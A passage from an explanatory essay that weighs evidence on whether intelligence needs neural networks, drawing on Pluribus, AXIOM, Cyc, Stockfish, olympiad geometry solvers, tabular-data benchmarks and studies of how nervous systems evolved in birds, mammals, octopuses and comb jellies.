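A second experiment makes luck a much less plausible explanation. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, two well-known champions, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not collude, because the program never adapts to particular opponents. Pluribus won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. A program no better than its opponents would do this well by luck 1.4 per cent of the time, and would do this well in both experiments about once in 2,500 attempts.

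A third professional, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, later played the same number of hands. He lost 5 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 10, so he could be slightly better than the program. It is therefore safer to describe the program as stronger than most elite professionals than as stronger than everyone.

The professionals talked about Pluribus as they would about a person. Ferguson told Facebook AI that "he" was very good at getting value from strong hands and hard to pin down. Michael Gagliano said that it made several plays that people don't make, especially in the size of its bets. Pluribus often started a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous one, which players conventionally consider a mistake. In a hand shown by Carnegie Mellon University, it made a huge bluff against professionals and won the pot.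 Chess players long thought of bluffing and unpredictability as human strengths, but Pluribus developed both by adding up regrets.

### Is there a neural network in Pluribus?

Pluribus was not a deep learning system, although it learned by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, and came partly from a laboratory known for deep learning. DeepStack, which beat professionals at two-player poker a few years earlier, did use neural networks.

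The paper and its supplement describe each part of Pluribus, and none of the parts is a neural network or uses gradient descent. The regrets are whole numbers in a big table, with an entry for each action in each group of situations, and simple arithmetic turns them into probabilities. The grouping of cards in the blueprint comes from $k$-means clustering, a standard method that repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest of several centres and then moves each centre to the average of its items. Pluribus did not use a GPU at any stage.

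Like a neural network, Pluribus has an enormous number of values that nobody set by hand, and it improved with experience. In Sutton's terms, it combines search and learning, so it fits the Bitter Lesson without being a neural network. But it lacks representation learning, since it relies on groups of situations that a separate procedure made beforehand, using features that suit poker.

Pluribus's low cost also bears on whether neural networks lead because of money. Facebook AI contrasts Pluribus with game-playing systems that commonly cost millions of dollars to train, and takes it as evidence that new approaches with modest resources can still lead the field. This was true in poker, but the $144 covers only the final run, not the 16 years that Sandholm's group had spent on the methods.

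### AXIOM

Unlike Deep Blue and Pluribus, which started with the rules of their games, AXIOM, from the company VERSES, starts with only the picture on the screen, the available actions and the score. It has no neural network and represents the world with four mixture models, according to *AXIOM* (2025). A mixture model treats observations as coming from several overlapping clusters, each with its own centre and spread. For instance, it might describe a crowd's heights as one cluster for adults and another for children.

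- The first model groups pixels into objects by colour and position.
- The second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so that whatever AXIOM learns about one red ball applies to the next.
- The third holds a collection of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, that any object can use. Each is a linear rule, like "add the velocity to the position".
- The fourth connects situations to motions and rewards. It might link "the ball is close to the paddle" to a change of direction, or "the ball is at the bottom edge" to losing a point.

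None of these models starts with the right number of clusters, so AXIOM adds them as observations arrive. It adds one when the best existing cluster gives a new observation a likelihood below a threshold. The threshold is the likelihood a new cluster would give, multiplied by a setting called $\alpha$, so a higher $\alpha$ makes the model grow more readily. If the best existing cluster gives a likelihood of 0.001 and a new one would give 0.01, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 sets the threshold at 0.005, and AXIOM adds a cluster. An $\alpha$ of 0.05 sets it at 0.0005, and the observation joins an existing cluster.

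If its models only grew, AXIOM would end up with a long list of separate incidents. So every 500 frames, it tries merging similar clusters in the fourth model, and keeps a merger if the simpler model predicts rewards and motions at least as well. For example, a few occasions when the ball hit the bottom of the screen and AXIOM lost a point can become a single rule about the whole bottom edge. Without merging, AXIOM's average score fell from 190 to 45 in one game and from 206 to 48 in another.

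Learning within a cluster doesn't require gradient descent. If four observations average 10 and the next is 15, the new average is (4 × 10 + 15) / 5 = 11. This calculation gives the exact answer directly, without reducing an error in small steps. The paper's appendix calls one step a "natural-gradient update", but that step takes a weighted average of old and new statistics and doesn't use backpropagation.

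To choose an action, AXIOM simulates up to 512 sequences of future actions and favours those it predicts will bring reward or useful information. Seeking information leads it to explore. This approach, called active inference, comes from a theory of what brains do, so AXIOM imitates the brain without copying how neurons are connected. VERSES markets it as a "digital brain".

### AXIOM's scores

The paper compares AXIOM with two deep learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, after 10,000 steps on each of ten games. DreamerV3 comes from Google DeepMind and learns a neural model of its surroundings. These are the average total rewards over ten runs:

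| Game | AXIOM | DreamerV3 | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −114 | −90 |
| Bounce | 27 | 14 | −1 |
| Cross | −68 | −27 | −48 |
| Drive | −49 | −45 | −37 |
| Explode | 180 | 35 | 101 |
| Fruits | 182 | 60 | 86 |
| Gold | 190 | −21 | −26 |
| Hunt | 206 | 6 | 4 |
| Impact | 189 | 168 | 122 |
| Jump | −55 | −55 | −96 |

AXIOM beats DreamerV3 on seven games, ties on Jump and does worse on Cross and Drive, although according to the paper's text it at least matches both rivals on every game. Its lead is very large on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. On Bounce and Impact the lead is smaller than the variation between runs, so it could be luck. A version of AXIOM that doesn't seek information scored −7 on Cross and −32 on Drive, beating DreamerV3 on both, but it would be unfair to pick the best version for each game after seeing the results.

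AXIOM also had far fewer parameters than DreamerV3, between 0.3 and 1.6 million compared with 420 million. On the same kind of GPU, it took about half an hour per game, while DreamerV3 took two and a half hours. This slightly weakens the idea that only neural networks can run well on modern chips.

One reason for caution is that the people who built AXIOM also built the benchmark, Gameworld 10k. The games show plain coloured shapes that move smoothly and rarely interact, and AXIOM assumes from the start that the world consists of such objects. People make similar assumptions, which developmental psychologists think are partly innate, so building them in is legitimate. But DreamerV3 has to learn them, and a test of 10,000 steps gives it little time to do so. The paper confirms that the neural systems improved with longer training in the games where they had still been playing no better than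 chance. The result therefore shows that AXIOM learned faster in a world that suited it, but doesn't show which system would eventually play better.

There is little outside confirmation of AXIOM's results. Soothsayer Analytics (2025), a consultancy, assessed AXIOM's theory and its results against DreamerV3 on the same ten games. VERSES calls this independent validation and hosts the report itself. Its own summary gives AXIOM a normalised score of 0.77 and DreamerV3 0.48, but these averages don't show how much of the lead comes from four games. No unconnected research group seems to have published a replication, and no published version of AXIOM seems to play visually complicated games. VERSES's *Active Inference Research* page lists later work with simulated robots, which uses the same general theory but doesn't test the game results.

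According to the paper, the main obstacle is that AXIOM's assumptions about objects were engineered. It argues that a system would have to discover such assumptions for itself before it could cope with Atari games or Minecraft.

### One task at a time

Deep Blue and Pluribus are enough to refute the historical claim, and AXIOM and Watson add some evidence against it. The claim's defenders can still refuse to call any of these systems intelligent, but they need a reason that doesn't assume intelligence requires a neural network. They can't object that the systems only follow a procedure, because a trained neural network does too. Objecting that we understand how the systems work is another example of the AI effect, and would eventually exclude neural networks as well.

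The best reason to exclude these machines is that they are narrow. Deep Blue couldn't play poker, and Pluribus couldn't answer quiz questions. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* calls Pluribus "poker-specific", and Facebook had no immediate plans for it after the match. AXIOM is the broadest in one respect, since the same program with the same settings can learn ten games, but it starts from scratch in each and the games resemble each other. But anyone who excludes the machines for this reason has given up the historical claim and is defending the general-systems claim, which is about systems that appear intelligent across many unrelated tasks.

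Deep Blue, Watson and Pluribus lack the breadth of a person or a language model, and combining them would not provide it. A system that sent each task to the right program would be good at three unrelated tasks, but adding a fourth would take another research project. A person or a language model can attempt a new task from a description of it, and what they know about one subject often helps with another.

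The methods behind these machines apply more widely than the machines do. Facebook AI points out that nothing in Pluribus's basic techniques is specific to poker, and regret minimisation has some mathematical guarantees in every finite game. However, to apply it to a new game, someone must write down the rules, decide which situations to treat alike and choose which actions to consider. Language also has no fixed list of moves and no agreed way of keeping score. A method can therefore apply to almost any game without showing how to build one system that plays them all, let alone one that can also use language.

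These machines were narrow, but perhaps not because they lacked neural networks. AlphaGo, which used neural networks, played only Go, and the network that reads handwritten digits can do nothing else. For most of the history of AI, every successful system was narrow, whatever its design. Broad machines appeared only with large language models, so among artificial systems, the evidence for the claim about general systems comes from a single family of closely related programs that is only a few years old.

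## Tasks on which neural networks and other methods both competed

Deep Blue and Pluribus won without neural networks, but their opponents were people. Tasks are more informative when researchers tried both neural networks and other methods on them, using the same data and scoring. If the other methods had a fair trial and lost, it is harder to attribute the success of neural networks to money and fashion.

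### Images and speech

In the ImageNet contest, programs had to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Entrants could train their programs on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. At first the leading entries relied on features designed by people. A typical feature recorded the direction of edges in a small patch of the picture, and a fairly simple statistical method then learned which features went with which label. The winning error rates were 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011.

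In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet, the deep network from Hinton's group, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had 26.2 per cent, no better than the previous year's winner. AlexNet's team had used some extra images, but its networks reached 16.4 per cent without them. This was about as fair a trial as AI research offers, because the organisers kept the test labels secret and researchers had been refining hand-designed features for a decade. Within two years nearly all the leading entries were deep networks.

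For decades, speech recognisers combined a hidden Markov model, which described how speech sounds follow one another, with a statistical model that judged how well each moment of audio matched each sound. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft replaced the sound-matching model with a deep network and trained both versions on the same 309 hours of telephone calls. The old version got 27.4 per cent of words wrong, and the new one 18.5 per cent. The old method needed about 2,000 hours of speech to do as well. This first winning system was a hybrid because it kept the Markov model, which networks later replaced too.

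### Translation and counting

Google Translate used phrase-based translation for about a decade. The program stored millions of short phrases with their likely translations, combined them into sentences, and used counts of word sequences to choose the most fluent version. In 2016 Google compared it with a neural system by asking bilingual people to score translations from 0 to 6. The average score for English to Spanish rose from 4.89 to 5.43, close to the 5.50 that human translators received. The average for Chinese to English rose from 3.69 to 4.26, compared with 4.64 for human translators. The neural system scored higher even though the old system had many more years of engineering behind it. The test used isolated sentences, so it missed errors that depend on context.

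Counting is also the most direct alternative to a neural language model. If "salt and" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "pepper" follows it 600 times, a counting model gives "pepper" a probability of 0.6. One standard test has about 800 million words of training text. In 2013 a good model that counted sequences of up to five words had a perplexity of 67.6, which means its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 68 equally likely words. By 2016 a neural network trained on the same text had reduced the perplexity to 30.

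More text alone would probably not be enough for methods that rely on counting, because even a huge collection contains only a tiny fraction of the possible sentences. Google was already using counts from up to two trillion words in 2007, and *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a model that counts sequences of any length in a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A trillion words make only about 50 billion sentences of 20 words. If a writer had just ten sensible choices for each word, there would be $10^{20}$ possible sentences of that length, and the collection could contain at most one in two billion of them.

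A counting model therefore has to shorten the context until it finds a match. Suppose it has to predict the next word of "The vet weighed the capybara and wrote down its". If "capybara and wrote down its" never appears in the collection, the model drops words from the left until only a common phrase such as "wrote down its" remains. That phrase leaves out the vet and the weighing, so the model may well predict "name". A neural network represents "capybara" by numbers similar to those for "rabbit" or "guinea pig", so it can use what it learned from sentences about those animals. The word "weighed" can also still influence its prediction.

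A model based purely on counts also gives zero probability to any continuation it has never encountered. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so one unseen continuation gives the whole text a probability of zero. Engineers avoid this by mixing in estimates from shorter sequences or from a neural model. *Infini-gram* reports that its counts can improve existing neural models, so the counts contain some information that the networks lack. Counting is therefore a useful supplement, but it has now been tried on trillions of words, so lack of data is no longer a good explanation for its failure to generalise.

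### Cyc

Another way to handle sentences nobody has written before is to give a program the knowledge people use to understand them. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to enter this knowledge by hand. His earlier discovery programs had made promising discoveries and then stalled, and he concluded that they needed a lot of common sense. *Obituary for Cyc*, a 2025 post quoting an essay by Yuxi Liu, describes the prediction that once people had supplied enough knowledge, Cyc would learn by reading and carry out scientific experiments on its own.

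Most common-sense knowledge is too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia. In *CYC*, a paper on the project's first decade, Lenat (1995) gives the example that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. He reports that the team had by then spent a person-century on the project and written about a million such statements. That is roughly 40 per person per working day.

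Liu's *Cyc* puts the project's eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years, or about $7 a rule. Liu concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence, and says the secrecy and insularity of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse. The secrecy also makes this conclusion less certain, because outsiders could rarely test the system. Stephen Wolfram, who admired Lenat, never managed to use it. His *Logic, Math and AI* calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed, if nothing else, how much one needs besides logic to represent the world.

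Cyc did some useful work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for financial firms that flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An old organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. A person can check every step of that reasoning, which is harder with a neural network. But each new customer required more interviews with experts and more hand-entered knowledge.

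Cyc was a long and well-funded project by the standards of its time. It had been running for 28 years when AlexNet won ImageNet after about six days of training on two gaming cards. It was cheap by the standards of the 2020s, when training GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million, according to OpenAI's Sam Altman. But language models became useful well before anyone had spent that much on one, while the knowledge that was supposed to let Cyc teach itself was never enough.

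### Go and chess

Games have exact rules, so a program can work out the consequences of a move without learning from examples. But it still has to evaluate positions it can't follow to the end of the game. Nobody had managed to write a good formula for this in Go, so the best programs before AlphaGo evaluated a position by playing it to the end many times with largely random moves. If the program won 540 of 1,000 such games, it valued the position at 0.54. Programs using this method reached the level of strong amateurs, but not of professionals.

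AlphaGo kept the tree search used by earlier Go programs and added neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. In 2015 a version running on one machine won 494 of 495 games against the leading Go programs, and in March 2016 a larger version beat Lee Sedol four games to one. The rival programs had been developed for years, and more random playouts would not have closed the gap.

In chess, by contrast, programs with hand-written evaluations were already far better than any person. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, beat the traditional program Stockfish in a 1,000-game match published in 2018, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. People argued about how fair the match was because the programs ran on different hardware.

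Stockfish's developers later ran a cleaner comparison. Their program looks ahead with the same kind of tree search as Deep Blue. Until 2020 it scored the positions it reached with a formula that experts had written using chess concepts and tuned through huge numbers of test games. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that could do the scoring instead. According to *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on evaluations of millions of positions, each produced by a search of moderate depth. In effect, the network learned to predict the result of such a search without running one.

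The network is fast because a typical move changes only a small part of the input. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the weights for its old square and adds those for its new one, instead of adding up the weights for the whole board again. Even so, Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined only about half as many positions per second as the old one.

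The version with the network still played much better, winning 24,193 of 60,000 fast test games, losing 8,543 and drawing the rest. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 63 per cent, a lead of about 93 points on the Elo rating scale. In a test with more time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 points. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts the next official release 130 points above its predecessor, though that includes other improvements. Stockfish 13 added at least 35 more, partly because its developers had retrained the network on billions of positions.

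For a while the developers kept the old formula for positions in which one side was well ahead in pieces, because these are easy to judge and speed matters more than subtlety. The Chessprogramming wiki records a gain of 20 points from this compromise. The network later replaced the formula entirely, including the human judgement built into it, but Stockfish still uses a search that follows exact rules. Stockfish in 2020 lost about 90 points without the network and was still far stronger than any human, but without the search it would have chosen moves by looking only one move ahead. It is therefore a hybrid that gets most of its strength from its symbolic part, unlike a language model with a code interpreter.

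### Olympiad geometry

Symbolic methods had a better chance in geometry, because every step of a proof follows from rules. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry and a set of 30 problems based on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine applies rules until it has derived everything it can from the given facts. This often isn't enough, because many proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, one can add the midpoint of the third side. This splits the triangle into two with matching sides, and so with matching angles.

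AlphaGeometry's neural network proposes extra points. Trinh and colleagues generated 100 million artificial theorems and proofs to train it, about 9 million of which used extra points. The engine alone solved 14 of the 30 problems, and with the network it solved 25. The best earlier method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, solved 10 in their tests.

Wu's method turns geometry into algebra. Suppose a right-angled triangle has corners at $(0,0)$, $(a,0)$ and $(0,b)$, and $(x,y)$ is the midpoint of its longest side. Then $2x - a = 0$ and $2y - b = 0$. To show that the midpoint is equally far from $(0,0)$ and $(a,0)$, subtract one squared distance from the other:

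$$x^2 + y^2 - \left[(x-a)^2 + y^2\right] = 2ax - a^2 = a(2x - a).$$

This is a multiple of $2x - a$, which is zero, so the distances are equal. For harder problems, Wu's method systematically divides the conclusion by the hypotheses and checks that the remainder is zero.

Three months later, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* that the method solved 15 of the problems, although they could translate only 26 into their software's format. It solved 14 of them in under five seconds each on a laptop, whereas Trinh and colleagues had allowed 48 hours per problem. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine together solved 21 without a neural network. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the problems that Wu's method solved, so Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry system together could solve 27.

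Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, went further with a solver called HAGeo. It also adds points, but it finds them by measuring an accurate diagram and looking for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point or the midpoint of a segment lying on a circle. It picks up to six of these points at random, runs its deduction engine, and tries others if that fails. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, it solved 28 of the 30, and an IMO gold medallist checked the proofs.

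| System | Neural network? | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, first test | No | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone | No | 14 |
| Wu's method, retested | No | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with hand-made rules for adding points | No | 18 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | No | 25 |
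| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with solving only 24 problems, because they found an error in one of its published proofs. An average gold medallist would solve about 25.9 of these problems. The score for AlphaGeometry2 comes from *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), which describes a larger language model, a faster engine and a better search.

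The most surprising result in the table is that, with a good enough engine, choosing points at random works about as well as AlphaGeometry's original neural network did. This suggests that much of the network's contribution was to compensate for a slow engine. HAGeo's engine takes 1.75 seconds on average, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's, and it can also handle one point defined in two different ways.

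HAGeo's designers had the advantage of hindsight, since the 30 problems had been public for years. They also tested their solver on 409 other olympiad problems. It solved 263 with 2,048 attempts per problem, while adding points at random solved 204 and AlphaGeometry solved 177. However, they narrowed AlphaGeometry's search to fit their machine, pursuing 16 lines of attack at once instead of the original 512, so AlphaGeometry's score is probably too low. HAGeo also solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 olympiads in under 20 seconds each, which is better evidence that it isn't just tuned to old problems.

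Neural networks have meanwhile begun to solve olympiad problems without a symbolic engine. OpenAI's o1 solved none of the 30 problems in the tests published with AlphaGeometry2. But *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Each solved five of the six problems, which cover all the olympiad's topics. HAGeo solves only geometry problems, and someone must first translate them into its formal language.

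### Tables of data

Tabular data, such as a bank's loan records or a hospital's patient records, was for years the best counterexample to the idea that deep learning beats every other method. Boosted decision trees usually did better. They are built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. Suppose three flats rent for 800, 1,000 and 1,500 pounds a month. A first guess of 1,100 for each, their average, leaves errors of −300, −100 and +400. A small tree might separate the two cheaper flats, whose average error is −200, from the third, whose error is +400. Adding half of each correction changes the predictions to 1,000, 1,000 and 1,300, and the next tree is fitted to the remaining errors. Trees easily handle odd distributions and columns of different kinds, and they train quickly.

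The developers of TabPFN, a transformer from the company Prior Labs, trained it in advance on millions of artificial tables. A user then supplies a real table, including the known answers, and the network predicts the missing ones without changing its weights. Networks used to do badly on small tables because they had too little to learn from, but TabPFN has done most of its learning before it sees the table. Prior Labs says in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that networks of this kind have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks.

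Other people's results are more mixed. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), from Huawei and Peking University, compared methods at their default settings on 1,815 tables that were small enough for an older version of TabPFN, v2. Boosted trees did best on 31.6 per cent of the tables, ordinary neural networks on 33.9 per cent and TabPFN on 34.5 per cent. TabPFN is also a neural network, so networks did best on 68.4 per cent in total, although the researchers call the result a near-tie between three approaches. The total overstates the networks' lead a little, because the researchers entered more networks than tree methods and counted the best from each group.

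Newer versions of TabPFN do better on some kinds of data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, a leading tree method, on 13 of 14 tables about whether borrowers would default and on six of seven about how much lenders would lose. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 142 tables and found that pretrained networks were clearly better than everything else on half of them and matched the best alternative on another 20 per cent. They fell behind other methods, including trees and ordinary neural networks, on tables with more than 100,000 rows and when predicting for a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Several of this study's researchers work for Prior Labs, so its unfavourable findings are more persuasive than its favourable ones.

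The most recent comparison, *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (October 2026), is consistent with these results. On two large collections of intensive-care records, the tree method XGBoost scored 0.819 and 0.792, while TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and 0.759. TabPFN-3 was slightly ahead on small tables about diabetes and heart disease, but by less than the variation between runs. The first results for each new version may also be too favourable. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) concluded that the original TabPFN v2 paper made the model look better than later independent work supports, and noted that the next version was too new to have had the same scrutiny.

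Tree-based methods are therefore still useful, especially for large, awkward tables, but they no longer routinely outperform neural networks. Pretraining helped most on small tables, where people had expected neural networks to remain weak.

### How much unequal effort explains

Geometry is the clearest case in which researchers had neglected methods that don't use neural networks. When AlphaGeometry appeared, it had solved 25 problems, while the best earlier method had solved 10. A small team with a laptop soon raised the score without networks to 21, and another team raised it to 28 in less than two years. Most of the original 15-problem gap was due to how little work people had put into the alternatives, rather than to the limits of those methods. A published lead over an old baseline can mislead in any field, because researchers have little reason to improve the method they are trying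 to beat.

The same explanation works much less well for images, speech and translation, where the older methods had the larger research communities when networks overtook them. Networks did benefit from the hardware lottery, but cheap chips only explain how researchers could train the speech network, not why it learned so much more than the older method from the same 309 hours of calls.

Catching up was also easier in geometry because a program can check whether a proof is valid, so it can try thousands of extra points and stop when one works. Chess and Go give similar feedback at the end of each game. Nobody can write down rules for deciding whether a photograph shows a leopard or whether a translation sounds natural, so a search would first need some other good way to check its guesses, and the best ones anyone has built for such tasks are neural networks.

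This matters for the claim that only neural networks have appeared intelligent across many unrelated tasks, because a broad system needs perception and language to take in its problems. HAGeo needs no neural network to find a proof, but Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to translate the problems for their larger test into HAGeo's formal language. Fewer than 20 per cent of the problems passed automatic translation and checking, and people had to correct the rest.

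Having received less effort than neural networks is still a better defence for methods that have never had a large trial, such as NARS and AERA. Counting methods have been tried on trillions of words and Cyc has received 2,000 person-years of work, so it is reasonable to treat their failures as evidence against them.

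## Nervous systems and organisms without neurons

Life has been evolving for more than three billion years, while engineers have been trying to build intelligence for only about 70. If intelligence had evolved from scratch several times and used neurons every time, that would strongly support the claim that no other route is workable. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the cases are independent and on whether anything without neurons has behaved intelligently.

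### Birds and mammals

Crows use tools and ravens plan ahead, although their brains look very different from ours. The mammalian neocortex has six layers, while birds have clumps of neurons instead. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes how Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains in the 1960s. In one of the clumps, the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), he found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals inherited them from a common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later found that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different parts of the embryonic brain, and concluded that they evolved separately.

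In February 2025 *Science* published three studies of how birds and mammals build a brain circuit with three groups of neurons. The first receives signals from the senses, the second combines them, and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared chicks, mice and geckos. To find out when each group of neurons formed, they injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that only dividing cells take up. In the chick's DVR, the neurons that receive sensory signals formed first, and the last to form in the same part of the DVR don't join the circuit at all. In the mouse neocortex, other neurons form before the ones that receive sensory signals, and the ones that combine signals form last.

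The team also recorded which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were much alike in chicks and mice, but excitatory neurons, which make up the three stations, were mostly different.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits evolved separately, on the stated assumption that an inherited circuit should still develop as it did in the ancestor. The same dating method gave this assumption some support by showing that neurons in the cerebellum form in the same order in several species. But evolution can change how a structure develops without changing the adult structure much, and some biologists treat neurons as related if their gene activity matches, wherever they form.

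*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 91,829 cells from adult chickens and compared them with cells from lizards and mice. All three animals shared most types of inhibitory neuron, as well as the excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Their other excitatory neurons had diverged.

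They also found that some bird neurons from two different embryonic regions become alike late in development. This weakens both arguments in the old dispute. Puelles relied on embryonic position, which is an imperfect guide to what a neuron becomes, while Karten relied on resemblance between adult circuits, which can evidently arise without a shared starting point.

One link between bird and mammal excitatory neurons does seem to hold up. Neurons in the mesopallium, another part of the bird brain, resemble those in the deep layers of the neocortex. The preprint by Zaremba and colleagues called this homology, meaning inheritance from a common ancestor, but the published abstract of *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* says only that the patterns of gene activity are "akin". The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities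 between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. It found the same resemblance, and again inhibitory neurons were far more alike across species than excitatory ones.

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the first study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison fits because birds and bats inherited forelimbs from a common ancestor but evolved wings separately. Birds and mammals likewise inherited several types of neuron, then seem to have evolved their advanced circuits separately.

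Experts still disagree about how to read the results. Maria Tosches, who wrote a commentary on them for *Science*, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün thought the results fitted Karten's ideas better. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* says the correspondence between these brain regions has long been debated.

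### Octopuses and comb jellies

The octopus is a clearer case of separately evolved intelligence. Its last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and can open jars and escape from aquarium tanks. In *Evolution of brains and computers*, Solé and Seoane count octopuses, birds and mammals as cases in which very different brains produce similar minds. Insects may be another case. Honeybees can learn to choose whichever symbol matches one they have just seen, and can then apply the same rule to smells.

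All these animals inherited their neurons. The only serious candidates for a second origin of neurons are comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim with rows of beating hairs. According to *Evolutionary origin of the nervous system from Ctenophora prospective* (Sachkova, 2024), the only animals without neurons are sponges, placozoans (tiny flat sea animals) and a few parasites whose ancestors probably had them.

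The argument depends partly on which group branched off first. Suppose comb jellies did, followed by sponges and then placozoans. If neurons evolved only once, before comb jellies branched off, sponges and placozoans must both have lost them, which makes three changes (one gain and two losses). Two separate origins would require only two gains. If sponges branched off before comb jellies, a single origin requires one gain and one loss, so both accounts need two changes. But neurons are probably much easier to lose than to evolve, so counting changes doesn't settle the question.

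The order of branching is also disputed. Studies since 2008 have alternated between the two answers, according to Scientific American. In 2023 Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared which genes share a chromosome in different species. Some groups of genes had merged in sponges and most other animals but were still separate in comb jellies and the single-celled relatives of animals, which suggests that comb jellies branched off first. A November 2025 study put sponges first, but Science retracted it three months later (*Retraction of Research Article*, 2026), after the researchers reported errors in their analysis.

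Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, reconstructed part of a young comb jelly's nerve net in three dimensions. The five neurons they traced were fused inside one continuous membrane, with no synapses between them, though the net did have synapses with the cells that move the animal. Signals also travel more slowly in comb jellies than in the nerve nets of other animals. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* adds that comb jellies use an unusual set of signalling molecules and lack several that other animals rely on. It presents these as arguments for a separate origin, but describes the fusion as more likely to be a later specialisation.

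However, Scientific American notes that a second origin of neurons seems implausible at first sight, because they are complicated cells that are rather similar across the animal kingdom. OIST's *Into the brain of comb jellies* describes a 2022 study that supports a single origin. Burkhardt and colleagues leave the question open, and the evidence doesn't yet justify a firmer conclusion.

Comb jellies have something like an elementary brain. In *The 3D architecture of the ctenophore aboral organ*, Ferraioli, Digel and colleagues (2026) mapped a sensory organ where the nerve net converges. The organ has about 900 cells, according to ScienceAlert's *The comb jelly brain is far more complex than we ever realized*. In the University of Bergen's *This marine animal is making researchers rethink the origin of the brain*, Burkhardt says that centralised nervous systems seem to have evolved more than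 once. The organ also senses gravity, and reviewers of *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* point out that the circuit it uses for this resembles one in marine worms.

### How the count changes

| What counts as an origin | Independent cases |
|---|---|
| Neurons themselves | One, or two if comb jellies evolved theirs separately |
| A centralised nervous system | At least two, if the comb jelly's organ counts |
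| Flexible problem-solving with inherited neurons | Octopuses, probably birds and mammals separately, and perhaps insects |

Counting birds, mammals and octopuses as three separate discoveries of intelligence relies on the last row. Those cases are good evidence that neurons can support intelligence when arranged in several different ways. They are much weaker evidence that nothing else would have worked, because all three lineages already had neurons when they began to evolve complex brains. A lineage with working neurons faces little selection pressure to evolve a second, competing signalling system. On whether intelligence needs neurons at all, there are only one or two independent cases, and the possible second is a comb jelly, which is not considered very intelligent.

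Plants and fungi, which have no neurons, have had a very long time to evolve something as capable as an octopus, but haven't. This could be because it is hard to do without neurons, or because a plant that can't move would gain little from it.

### Slime moulds

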